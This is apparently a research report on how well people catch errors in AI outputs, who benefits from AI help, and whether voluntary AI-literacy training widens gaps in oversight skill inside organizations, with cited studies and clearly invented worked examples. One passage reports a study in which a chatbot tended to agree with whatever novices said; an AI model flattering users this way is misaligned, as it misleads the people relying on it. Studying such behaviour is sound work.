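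Courses could also teach people what to check an output against. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check facts that an AI had extracted from articles. About 30 per cent of these extracted facts were wrong. Some people had the full article, some had the three most relevant passages and some had an AI-written explanation of the answer. People with the passages judged the answers about as well as those with the full article, and faster. Those with the explanations were also fast but missed more errors. The experiment didn't include any training, but it suggests that a course should teach people to check the source instead of asking the chatbot to explain its answer.

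### How long the effects last

Almost nobody has measured whether these effects last. Participants in the Estonian and LLMimic experiments took their tests straight after the training. Among the comparisons of trained and untrained people described here, the longest known gap between training and testing was two days, in the study of French pupils. Employers therefore have no good evidence on whether staff will still check AI outputs more carefully months after a course.

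Errors were also far more common in these experiments than most employers would tolerate. Half of the recommendations in the Estonian experiment were wrong, as were half of those given to one group of physicians. A clerk whose assistant makes one serious mistake in every 50 letters has much less reason to stay alert, and may go weeks without finding one. To test a course under those conditions, an employer could offer it to randomly chosen staff, slip a few drafts with added errors into the normal flow of work some months later, and compare how many errors were caught by staff who were offered the course and staff who weren't.

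## Who can catch AI errors, and who gains most from help?

People who know a subject well catch more AI errors in it than people who don't, but even specialists miss many. Knowing about AI seems to help too, though there is less evidence for this. In most studies, the people whose work improves most with an AI assistant are those who did worst without one. But someone can produce much better work with an assistant and still be unable to tell when the assistant is wrong.

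### Experience helps but doesn't protect

The best-known evidence on experience comes from radiology. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with advice from what they believed was an AI system. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The system suggested the right category for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. It then suggested the wrong one for 12 of the other 40.

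| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would have concluded that experience hardly mattered. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still got over half of the cases wrong. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that the five very experienced radiologists had more than 15 years' experience on average. Each of them saw 12 wrong suggestions, so their result rests on only 60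 readings.

The researchers simulated the AI and chose its suggestions. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, notes that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use produce, and that the readings did not affect patients. The study also compared different mammograms, not the same ones with and without advice, so harder cases may explain some of the drop. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often radiologists follow bad advice in a hospital, but they are better evidence that inexperienced readers are easier to mislead.

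A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did compare the same cases with and without AI. Nine readers went through 20 brain scans twice. Of the scans on which the AI raised false alarms, inexperienced readers rated 63 per cent unremarkable when they worked alone, but only 23 per cent when they saw the AI's marks. The share fell from 60 to 47 per cent for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63 per cent for very experienced readers. Each group made only 30 such readings, too few to show that the most experienced readers are immune to the AI's false alarms.

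AI can also mislead people by missing something. Sánchez reviews an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service. On cancers the AI had failed to flag, their median detection rate was 71 per cent without the AI and 39 per cent with it. Omissions may be hard to catch in office work too. A housing officer checking a draft letter may notice a wrong appeal deadline but miss that the letter never mentions the right to appeal, because nothing on the page looks wrong.

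People don't always use the knowledge they have. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports the experiments described earlier, in which the model was usually wrong. It concludes that some participants must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out.

### Experts also reject good advice

Specialists may resist bad advice partly because they resist advice in general. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) compares dermatology professionals with non-experts doing an art task. When the professionals had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 85 per cent of the time on average, against 67 per cent for the non-experts. When they had been wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer only 10 per cent of the time, against 31 per cent for the non-experts. The two groups did different tasks, so expertise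 may not explain all of the difference.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises a similar finding by Jussupow and colleagues that experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices were more likely to follow incorrect advice. An employer that leaves all the checking to its most experienced staff may catch more errors but lose some of the benefit of a good tool.

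Experts who form their own view first have some protection even when they miss an AI error, because they have an earlier judgement to keep. Someone who starts from a finished draft does not. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. The experts caught 44 per cent of the errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the correct ratings. Although they missed more than half of the errors, they revised only 21 per cent of their own ratings after seeing a wrong AI rating.

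### Wrong advice with a source attached

Many AI tools now cite sources, which should make their answers easier to check. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They studied 46 physicians working in dermatology, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after specialist training. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. For each question, they then saw a language model's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and decided whether to change their own.

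Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 per cent to 82.6 per cent when they reconsidered their answers with the model. They changed a wrong answer to a right one 110 times and a right answer to a wrong one 23 times. No group reconsidered its answers without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the question twice.

In 48 cases, the physician had been right and the model was wrong. When physicians judged that none of the cited passages supported the model's answer, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases (92 per cent). When they judged that at least one passage did, they kept their own in 8 of 23 (35 per cent).

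These numbers are small, and the physicians decided which passages were supportive. Physicians who already found the model's answer persuasive may have been more likely to see support for it, in which case the passage didn't change their minds. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can be about the right disease or drug but lack the evidence needed to settle the question, and that the physicians couldn't reliably tell when it did.

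This limits how much "check the source" can help someone who doesn't know the subject. Irons and colleagues' participants did well with relevant passages, but they were checking facts that an AI had extracted from an article, which is easier than deciding whether a guideline settles a particular patient's case. Similarly, a new recruit at the council can find a policy that gives tenants 14 days to appeal and not realise that it covers a different kind of decision.

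### What AI literacy adds

Some evidence suggests that people who know more about chatbots are more likely to reach the right answer when a chatbot gives a wrong one. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people searched for information with a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. When it was, each extra point on the study's measure of chatbot literacy was associated with about 50 per cent higher odds of reaching the right answer, and each extra point of trust with about 30 per cent lower odds. The researchers didn't assign literacy at random, so the more literate participants may also have been better at finding information in general.

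*Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems* (Jung, Jeon and Babon-Ayeng, 2026) directly compared knowledge of home energy with knowledge of AI. The researchers asked 85 people to use ChatGPT to find five ways for a household to cut its energy bills, and grouped them by how they rated their own knowledge of each subject. The groups differed on only one of 20 measures, how well they identified the relevant appliances, and AI literacy accounted for that difference.

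That is weak evidence for AI literacy. If neither kind of knowledge mattered and the 20 measures were independent, the chance of at least one statistically significant difference would still be 64 per cent. Jung and colleagues suggest that the model may have evened out differences in expertise. That may be true for this task, but they planted no errors in the model's advice, so the experiment provides little evidence about who would have caught them.

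The earlier research that Jung and colleagues review offers more evidence that domain expertise helps people judge how far to trust an AI. Dikmen and Burns found that people who knew about lending matched their trust more closely to an AI adviser's reliability when making loan decisions. Nourani and colleagues found that domain experts adjusted their trust as they saw how an AI performed, while novices kept relying on it too much. In most research of this kind, people accept or reject one recommendation at a time, which is more like checking AI outputs than a long conversation about energy bills is.

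Nobody yet knows how much error detection depends on each kind of knowledge. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, finds that studies often don't relate their measures to people's expertise or the difficulty of the task. The two kinds of knowledge can also be hard to separate. *What Does It Take to Research with AI?* (2026), a review of the skills researchers need, treats domain expertise and oversight of AI outputs as a single competency, because spotting a subtle error usually takes knowledge of the subject.

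### Doing the work and checking it

Some AI outputs are much easier to check than to produce. For example, when an AI marks a spot on a scan, a doctor can look at that spot. But Sánchez argues that checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, so people who couldn't have reached the right diagnosis may not recognise it.

This might explain the results of a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. Fifty physicians worked through difficult cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76 per cent with it and 74 per cent without, although GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Even a very accurate model helps little if people can't tell when to trust its answers. The trial didn't test this explanation, though, and the physicians may instead have written poor prompts.

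In other kinds of work, AI has helped weaker performers a great deal. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), 1,174 adults in Argentina did a typical office task. They had to answer a boss's email about a business problem with a diagnosis and a solution, using a short report. The less educated group had finished secondary school but completed less than half of a degree, if they had started one. Some people in each group, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1 that already had the report.

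Then, without AI, everyone explained the root cause of the same problem, as if the boss had asked them in person, and answered two multiple-choice questions about it. The table gives the more educated group's lead in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary.

| | Participants who never had AI | Participants who had AI for the main task |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | 0.548 | 0.139 |
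| Follow-up without AI | 0.300 | 0.200 |

If the scores followed a bell curve, a lead of 0.548 standard deviations would put the average person in the more educated group ahead of about 71 per cent of the less educated group. AI removed three-quarters of that lead, and less educated people with AI did much better than more educated people without it.

In the follow-up, the gap was only a third smaller among people who had used AI, and that reduction could easily be due to chance. But using AI didn't leave people worse off, and the less educated participants who had used it did slightly better in the follow-up than those who hadn't.

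A manager who reads only the replies to the boss's email sees the small gap of 0.139. The follow-up is a better guide to who would notice a wrong diagnosis, because noticing one depends on understanding the problem. Among participants who asked the assistant for a lot of help, those who spent little time on the task scored 0.67 standard deviations lower in the follow-up than those who spent longer, though their replies were just as good. A good reply therefore doesn't show whether its writer could defend the diagnosis.

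The chat records also suggest that people used the assistant's text differently depending on their education. About 64 per cent of those who used the assistant pasted its text into their answer in full, and less educated users were 10 percentage points more likely to do so. More educated users more often paraphrased it or combined it with their own writing. Pasting a good answer is sensible if you have read it carefully, but the records can't show who read carefully.

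The experiment didn't measure scrutiny directly. The follow-up tested how well participants understood and remembered a problem they had just worked on, and the researchers planted no errors in the assistant's answers. The idea that the gap in scrutiny stayed the same is therefore inferred from the gap in understanding. A direct test would give some participants an assistant with a wrong diagnosis and count how many in each group passed it on to the boss.

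Hayden and colleagues found a similar pattern among medical students. Those who did worst beforehand improved most with a chatbot, no doubt partly because they had the most room to improve. The students were also poor judges of whether the chatbot had helped them.

Weaker performers don't always gain from AI help. Cruces and colleagues describe an experiment by Otis and colleagues that gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser. It helped those whose businesses had been doing well and hurt those whose businesses had been doing badly. This may be because the entrepreneurs had to work out which advice suited their own business, whereas the Argentine task came with all the information needed to solve it.

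### Who learns most from studying with AI

People who are good at working with AI may also learn more from it. In an experiment resembling self-paced training, Anand and Idan (2026, *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*) asked 179 university students, mostly engineers, to teach themselves how language models work for at least three hours a day over three days. Students chosen at random could use only ChatGPT, and the rest could use anything except language models. The ChatGPT group earned 56 per cent of the points in the final exam, and the others earned 48 per cent.

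Students with more "AI interaction competence", or skill in getting, filtering and checking a model's outputs, benefited significantly more from ChatGPT than other students. Beginners with a lot of this skill gained the most, while those with little of it gained much less. Students with high grades or more knowledge of the topic didn't benefit significantly more than others.

The paper lists a self-rating of this competence among the survey questions but later says that participants never rated it and that the researchers inferred it from behaviour. If the measure was a self-rating, it may partly reflect confidence. The students were also learning about language models, so skill with chatbots may have helped them more than it would in a subject such as tax law. The exam tested their knowledge of the topic, not whether they could catch an AI's mistakes.

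Some beginners using ChatGPT also received an outline of the essential topics and the order in which to study them. They scored 45 per cent on average, against 38 per cent for those without it, and their scores varied less. The outline seemed to help most where AI interaction competence was low. Neither result quite met the usual standard for statistical significance. An extra hour of study a day made no difference. The outline gave beginners an idea of what to ask about, which they couldn't easily get from ChatGPT without already knowing the subject.

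Students who preferred studying with language models tended to be more competent with them, but the correlation was weak (0.26). An employer that fills an AI course with enthusiasts will therefore get a mix of people who are already good at using AI and people who only like it.

### What people do with information about risks

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) examines how people respond to more detailed warnings. Of 500 American adults, 384 read cards about the risks of language models, with examples of flawed answers to health questions. The other 116 saw only the standard notice that AI can make mistakes. All 500 then rated their trust in AI for health information and their confidence in deciding when to use it.

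The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5 but didn't significantly change average confidence, which was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without. Among people who saw only the standard notice, those who knew least about AI were the most trusting and the most confident. The cards lowered trust most among people with low AI literacy, while confidence rose only among those with high AI literacy.

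Zhou and colleagues measured literacy with just two questions and didn't test whether anyone made better decisions. Higher confidence isn't necessarily an improvement, since overconfident people might do better with less of it. Still, the result suggests that people need some knowledge of AI before a warning can help them decide when to use it.

Participants' comments also suggest that a warning may do little to improve people's ability to catch AI errors. Many wrote that they should be careful and verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how. One said some of the example answers had seemed fine until the card explained what was wrong with them.

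### What a short course can supply

A short AI course can give someone who lacks subject knowledge a better idea of when to be careful. They can learn that an AI answer may invent details, cite sources that don't support its claims, or leave out something important. They can also learn which outputs to pass to a colleague who knows the subject. This could help a new recruit who would otherwise send every draft without checking it.

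A training course can't tell people what the right answer is, and they often can't judge whether an AI's answer is right just by reading it. PsyPost reports a study in which people rated inaccurate AI answers to medical questions about as highly as answers from a doctor. Lessons about a tool's weaknesses also work better in some subjects than in others. When Stringham and colleagues taught people where a language model tends to fail, they got better at anticipating its errors in 10 academic subjects but worse in four. Some descriptions of the model's weaknesses were probably harder to apply than others.

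*Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025) cites research showing that expert programmers inspect their data and verify assumptions more than novices do. A course can encourage novices to do the same, but habits are easier to teach than knowledge, and novices may still not know which assumptions are doubtful.

Encouraging scepticism can backfire on someone who holds a mistaken belief about the subject. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) describes a study in which 24 novices worked on machine learning problems with chatbots, one of which tended to agree with whatever they said. Half of the participants noticed no difference between that chatbot and a less agreeable one. One participant dismissed a chatbot's direct correction and later rated the chatbot as unreliable for making it, so telling that person to trust AI less would have strengthened the mistaken belief.

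Employers can make up for some of the missing knowledge by helping people while they check an output. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians who had already received AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. The advice contained planted errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT was in general, along with a score and a traffic-light colour for each piece of advice, based on ratings from three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, although the true difference could plausibly be from about 1 to 14 points. A council might similarly help a new housing officer by displaying its list of appeal deadlines beside every draft.

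## Does voluntary training widen the gap in oversight skill inside organizations?

Voluntary training widens the gap when staff who already check AI outputs well improve more on average than everyone else. This is likely if the course works and better-prepared staff are much more likely to finish it. However, no published study appears to examine how the ability to catch AI errors varies across one organization's staff, before or after a course. The case for a widening gap therefore rests on arithmetic, theoretical models and studies of related skills.

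### The gap condition

Let p be the share of a group that completes the training, and g the average gain in oversight skill among those who complete it. If people who don't finish gain nothing, the group's average skill rises by p × g. When the prepared group starts ahead, the gap between the two groups' averages widens if p × g is larger for the prepared group and narrows if it is smaller.

Public health researchers have long studied how programmes can widen gaps. *mHealth Technology Design and Evaluation for Early Childhood Health Promotion*, a review of health technology for young children, calls it "intervention-generated inequality" when a programme works better for people who are already advantaged. The inequality can arise in access, uptake, adherence or effectiveness. In the condition above, p covers the first three and g covers effectiveness.

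Some researchers expect programmes open to everyone to widen gaps. *Unequal Gain of Equal Resources across Racial Groups* summarises Ceci and Papierno's argument that the "haves" gain more from such programmes than the "have-nots". *Do multiple community-based interventions on health promotion tackle health inequalities?* describes media campaigns and individual education as typical examples of programmes that widen gaps, although reviews of the evidence are mixed. However, *Inequalities in the uptake of, adherence to and effectiveness of behavioural weight management interventions* cites British records suggesting that people in deprived groups may be more likely to use weight management services. An employer can't assume that an open offer of training favours the advantaged, so it has to count who finishes.

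### An invented example

Suppose an organization with 1,000 staff offers an optional course on checking AI outputs. "Prepared" describes how well people could check outputs before the course. All the figures are invented.

| | Well prepared | Middling | Least prepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 200 | 500 | 300 |
| Share who enrol | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| Share of enrolled who finish | 40% | 25% | 15% |
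| Number who finish | 40 | about 31 | 4 or 5 |
| p | 0.20 | 0.0625 | 0.015 |

About 76 people finish the training, and just over half of them come from the well-prepared fifth of the staff. Well-prepared employees are about 13 times as likely to finish as the least prepared, so the gap would widen unless each of the least prepared who finished gained about 13 times as much as each well-prepared finisher.

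Enrolment accounts for most of this difference. Well-prepared staff are five times as likely to enrol as the least prepared, and those who enrol are about 2.7 times as likely to finish. The second figure may be too high, since background hardly affected completion among the adults on Harvard and MIT's courses. Even if all three groups finished at the same rate, the least prepared who finished would each need to gain five times as much as the well-prepared to keep the gap from widening.

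The course also opens a gap within the well-prepared group, because only 40 of its 200 members finish. Those 40, less than a fifth of the organization's staff, were already good at checking and are now better.

### The choice of measure

Suppose the organization makes the course compulsory, and 90 per cent of the best prepared and 70 per cent of the least prepared complete it. If everyone who finishes gains the same amount, the gap between the two groups' averages grows by 0.20 of that gain (0.90 minus 0.70), compared with 0.185 (0.20 minus 0.015) under the voluntary course. The compulsory course widens the gap slightly more, but it trains 70 per cent of the least prepared instead of 1.5 per cent.

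Whether voluntary training widens the gap depends on how the gap is measured. Suppose that before the course the best-prepared employees catch 70 per cent of the errors in a test and the least prepared catch 40 per cent, and that finishing the course adds 10 percentage points for anyone.

| | Before | Voluntary | Compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught by the best prepared | 70% | 72% | 79% |
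| Errors caught by the least prepared | 40% | 40.15% | 47% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 30 | 31.85 | 32 |
| Errors caught, best prepared relative to least | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.68 |
| Errors missed, least prepared relative to best | 2.00 | 2.14 | 2.52 |

From the same test results, a manager will conclude that the compulsory course narrowed the gap if they use the ratio of catch rates, but that it widened the gap a lot if they use the ratio of miss rates. *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* warns of this problem with all-or-nothing conditions such as having a disease, where relative inequality depends on whether one counts the people who have it or those who don't.

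Ratios are also unstable when one of the numbers is small, as *Quantifying Inequalities in Childhood Immunization Using Summary Measures of Health Inequality* found when it compared 16 measures across 92 countries. If just two more of the 300 least prepared staff finished the voluntary course, the best prepared would be about 9 times as likely as the least prepared to finish, instead of 13 times, but the difference between the two groups' completion rates would hardly change. Reviews typically recommend reporting both differences and ratios, according to *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends*. An employer should also report each group's score, since neither differences nor ratios show whether the least prepared improved.

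On those scores the compulsory course is better, because both groups catch more errors than they would under the voluntary one. People who have to attend may pay less attention, but the least prepared would still gain more on average unless compulsion cut the benefit per finisher by more than about 98 per cent. For the best prepared, the threshold is about 78 per cent.

### When the gap doesn't widen

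Well-prepared staff may already know what an introductory course teaches, which would make g smaller for them. In the invented example, the gap would still widen slightly even if they gained only 1 point each and the least prepared gained 10, because the average would rise by 0.20 points for the well prepared and 0.15 for the least prepared. Redundant content narrows the gap only if the groups complete the course at more similar rates or the well prepared learn almost nothing from it.

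Training may not improve anyone's ability to check AI outputs. This is a real possibility for short, general courses, because there is little evidence that they help people tell wrong outputs from right ones. If g is zero for everyone, uneven enrolment leaves the skill gap unchanged, although it affects who holds certificates.

A course can also make people worse at checking AI outputs if it teaches them to get more out of a tool and they then trust the tool too much. The groups where the most people finish the course would be harmed most, so voluntary training would narrow the gap by making the best checkers worse.

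Enrolment may also be less lopsided than in the example. The InnovateUS courses attracted people with no experience of AI roughly in proportion to their numbers, so p may be similar for AI beginners and experienced users even where it differs sharply by schooling. But g may be higher for people who are already good with AI. The weakest AI users in Anand and Idan's experiment gained little from studying with ChatGPT, or even did worse, so a course that relies on a chatbot as the tutor could widen the gap even if everybody finished it.

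The condition leaves out what people learn from one another. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), a study of how office workers develop AI skills, treats colleagues as both a resource for learning and an influence on how people use the tools. If each of the 40 well-prepared finishers taught everything from the course to one colleague in the least prepared group, that group's average would rise almost ten times as much as it did from its own members who finished the course.

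But people tend to work beside colleagues with similar jobs and schooling, so much of the learning may stay within the prepared group. Secrecy also limits this learning. The same study cites a survey in which 53 per cent of employees did not tell their employers that they used generative AI, and people who hide their use cannot easily ask a colleague to check the output.

### A model in which skills drift apart

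Skills could also polarize without any training course. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, model workers who use an AI tool that sometimes fails. In the model, the quality of the work rises with the sum of the worker's skill, the worker's effort and the tool's help, until the task is complete. Workers put in only as much effort as seems worthwhile.

Three of the model's assumptions matter here. First, each worker forms an impression of whether the AI output is sound before deciding how much effort to make. More skilled workers' impressions are more accurate, and those of workers with no skill are no better than chance. Second, effort builds skill, so workers who put effort into a task tend to move up a skill level. Third, skill fades at a steady rate.

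If everyone were equally good at checking, less skilled people would put in at least as much effort as more skilled people, because they have more of the task left to do. That would help them catch up, and skill levels would cluster around a single peak. Unequal checking ability can reverse this pattern. If a tool finishes the task by itself four times out of five and fails the rest of the time, clerks who can't tell a good draft from a bad one may reasonably trust every draft, and so get no practice. Skilled clerks recognise and repair the failed drafts, which keeps their skills up.

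An example with invented rates shows how this splits a workforce. Suppose there are three skill levels. Each year, only 5 per cent of people at the bottom move up to the middle, because they rarely practise, while 20 per cent of those in the middle move up to the top, because they can spot and repair failures. Among people in the middle and at the top, 10 per cent of each group drop a level each year. A workforce of 1,000 would settle at 400 people at the bottom, 200 in the middle and 400 at the top.

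If nobody could recognise failures, only 5 per cent of the middle group would move up each year, and the groups would settle at about 570 people at the bottom, 290 in the middle and 140 at the top. If everyone could, people at the bottom would practise most and 30 per cent of them would move up each year, so the groups would settle at 100, 300 and 600. Both distributions have a single peak, at the bottom in the first case and at the top in the second.

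Aouad and colleagues prove that two peaks can arise under certain conditions. The main case requires a tool reliable enough that people who couldn't check it would depend on it. Workers must also learn to recognise its failures before they become so skilled that the task takes no effort. Tools that fail more than half the time can also produce polarization, but under tighter conditions.

The gap also depends on skills fading neither too slowly nor too quickly. In the invented workforce, about 735 people would end up at the top if only 4 per cent dropped a level each year, and about the same number would end up at the bottom if 25 per cent did.

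The assumption most open to challenge is that people who are better at a task are also better at checking AI outputs for it. The mammogram experiment supports this assumption, since very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions far better than inexperienced ones. Anand and Idan's results are evidence against it, because competence with AI predicted students' gains, while grades and knowledge of the topic did not. If checking is largely a separate skill, some people who are weak at the task will still notice the tool's failures and get practice by repairing them.

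Other changes would also stop the mechanism. An employer could require everyone to do some tasks without AI, which would give people at the bottom practice whether or not they trusted the tool. Workers in the model also ignore how today's effort affects their future skill, while a trainee hoping for promotion might not. Aouad and colleagues found that their productivity results hold when workers plan ahead, but their robustness checks don't cover polarization.

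The model doesn't include a training course, but it suggests why it matters who takes one. A course that helps the least skilled people recognise failures could start them practising, and the benefit would grow over time. If only the most skilled people took the same course, the split would remain.

### Small differences in checking ability

A related model, in *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), separates the ability to check work from the ability to do it. Workers can do a task themselves, hand it to an AI tool and accept the result, or hand it over and check the result. They choose the option that suits them best, given the time each takes and what they personally lose from a mistake.

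In this model, a clerk nearly always does best by delegating everything or nothing. One clerk may therefore write every letter while another, with almost the same checking ability, hands every letter to the assistant. The employer may lose more from a wrong letter than the clerk does, so a choice that makes sense for the clerk can lower the quality of the work. Access to AI makes good checkers more valuable to the employer and some poor checkers less valuable, even though nobody is careless or biased.

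A gain in checking skill may not lead to fewer errors, which complicates the gap condition. Huang and colleagues find that better checking ability can cause some workers to delegate too much, which lowers the quality of their work. A clerk who leaves a course slightly better at spotting wrong deadlines might give AI letters that would be safer to write without it. An employer should check the letters people send as well as their end-of-course scores.

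Both models describe what could happen, but neither used data on how skills changed in a real workforce. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) proposes a way to test a similar theory about how well people work without AI. In that theory, the outcome depends on how long people stick with one way of working compared with how quickly unused skills fade. If staff keep switching between using AI and doing without it, their habits and skills should be only weakly related. If they settle into one habit for years, a skill gap should open between those who use AI and those who don't. An employer could check this by combining records of AI use over time with occasional tests taken without AI.

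### Evidence from inside organizations

The closest evidence on AI comes from the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. *Generative AI and Accounting*, by Hallman, Kowaleski and colleagues, describes an analysis of 1.4 million prompts that 2,500 employees wrote over eight months. Nearly 90 per cent of the employees used AI regularly, but only about 5 per cent, or 125 people, used it in highly sophisticated ways. People above manager level were overrepresented in that group.

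*Behaviors Behind High‑Impact AI Use*, from the McCombs School of Business, reports that researchers scored more than 30 features of the prompts. Sophisticated users gave the model detailed directions, made it explain how it had reached an answer and refined its work over several exchanges. These habits may help people find errors, but nobody counted the errors they found. The 5 per cent figure depends on the cutoff the researchers chose. KPMG uses the findings in its work for clients. The firm has since run training for all its staff, so repeating the analysis would show whether the group has grown and whether more junior people have joined it.

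A different checking skill, spotting fraudulent emails, has been measured much better. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed 14,733 randomly chosen employees of a large company for 15 months in 2019 and 2020. The company sent each of them eight fake phishing emails during normal work and gave them a button for reporting anything suspicious. It recorded who reported the emails and who fell for them, for example by entering a password.

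Only 4,260 participants, or 29 per cent, ever reported an email, and 90 per cent of that group reported six or fewer. Office workers who used computers for a range of tasks reported 22 per cent of the fake emails they received, compared with 7.6 per cent for staff, such as shop workers, who mostly used one specialised program. People who rarely used a computer at work reported 10.2 per cent.

Reporting was much more concentrated than chance would explain. If all participants had been equally likely to report each fake email, about 8,000 would have reported at least one. Falling for the emails was only slightly more concentrated than chance would explain. The company had put warnings on some people's emails, which helped a lot. If everyone with the same kind of warning had been equally vulnerable, about 730 people would have fallen for two or more emails, and 896 did. These rough calculations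 from the published totals suggest that the company had a small group of active reporters but no comparably distinct group of people who repeatedly fell for the emails.

The most active reporters were only about 5 per cent more accurate than reporters in general. They differed mainly in how often they reported. Many of their colleagues may have recognised a fake email and deleted it without reporting it. If checking AI outputs works the same way, an organization could have plenty of people who notice errors but few who report them.

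Lain and colleagues also tested voluntary training. Half of the participants, chosen at random, were sent to a training page whenever they fell for a fake email, though they didn't have to read it. This half went on to fall for 2,730 emails in total, compared with 2,155 in the other half. In a follow-up questionnaire, 43 per cent of the respondents who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe. Because only people who fell for an email were sent to the page, p was higher for the less prepared, but g seems to have been negative. Training aimed at the least prepared can therefore also widen the gap if it makes them worse at the task.

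Phishing is an imperfect comparison for AI errors. An employee can learn a few signs of a fraudulent email, but noticing that an AI has given the wrong appeal deadline requires knowing the rules. The ability to catch AI errors therefore probably depends more on someone's job than the ability to spot phishing does.

Surveys about checking AI outputs don't settle the question, because they rely on self-reports and their results differ widely. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. About three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they did it at least some of the time. Euronews (2025) reported on a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, in which most employees admitted that they didn't fact-check AI results before using them at work. Both results can be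 true, since someone who checks one answer in ten checks some of the time but leaves most answers unchecked. Kelley and colleagues note that little research has examined how people check AI outputs in everyday settings.

There are better ways to measure how people check AI outputs. *Do Employees Double-Check AI?* (Chang-Chien, Shen and Perdana, 2026) outlines an experiment that would use system logs to record whether people verify AI text containing fabricated citations. The test in *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* is meant for workers outside IT. The researchers also asked some trainees whether they had ever disagreed with an AI system, and asked for examples. To see how the skill is spread, an employer could give a random sample of all its staff a test with planted errors and compare the results by job and schooling.

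Such a test needs many planted errors, or differences due to chance will look like differences in skill. Suppose 1,000 employees all have the same 40 per cent chance of catching any given error. With five planted errors, about 10 people would catch all of them and 78 would catch none, and a manager might conclude that the organization depended on 10 highly skilled checkers. Testing the same people again with new drafts would show whether those 10 were better than their colleagues.

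## When is it a problem that few people can check AI outputs?

Having few people who can check AI outputs does the most harm when outputs take effect before one of those people has read them, or when the person who spots an error can't stop the work. Otherwise, a few good checkers may be enough. Organizations have long relied on specialists for work that most of their staff can't do, such as auditing accounts.

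### The case for a few strong checkers

Newspapers employ editors and libel lawyers, and software companies employ security reviewers. Reporters and programmers still have to take care, but they don't need to be experts in libel or encryption. An organization could similarly give the job of checking AI outputs to a small team that knows both the tools and the subject.

Many weak checkers can't always replace a strong one. If several people read a draft and each notices different things, together they will catch more than any of them would alone. But ten people who don't know the council's appeal rules are hardly more likely than one such person to notice that the draft gives 14 days to appeal instead of 21.

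An employer can also train a small team in much more depth. A one-hour course for 1,000 employees takes 1,000 hours of staff time, the same as a 40-hour course for 25 people. Since short, general courses may do little to improve checking, an employer might reasonably prefer the longer course. Long courses don't guarantee good checking either, since planted errors misled physicians who had taken 20 hours of AI training. But the employer could choose the 25 people for their knowledge of the subject, which a 40-hour course couldn't teach.

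Specialists can also spot patterns more easily. Suppose the council's assistant keeps writing "14 days" because someone left an old policy in its files. A reviewer who reads 100 letters will see the mistake repeatedly and can get the file replaced, which corrects every later letter. Clerks who each see it once may fix their own drafts without telling anyone.

### The case for checking at every desk

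Specialists can catch only the errors that reach them. Suppose a specialist catches 80 per cent of the wrong letters they read, which is generous given how many errors experienced radiologists missed, and an ordinary clerk catches 40 per cent. If specialists read every letter, they will catch twice as many errors as clerks would. If they read only half of the letters, they will catch the same number as clerks reading all of them, and if they read less than half, they will catch fewer.

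Specialists never see much of what people produce with AI at work. For example, a manager might ask a chatbot to summarise a complaint before a meeting, act on the summary and close the window, leaving nothing for anyone to review.

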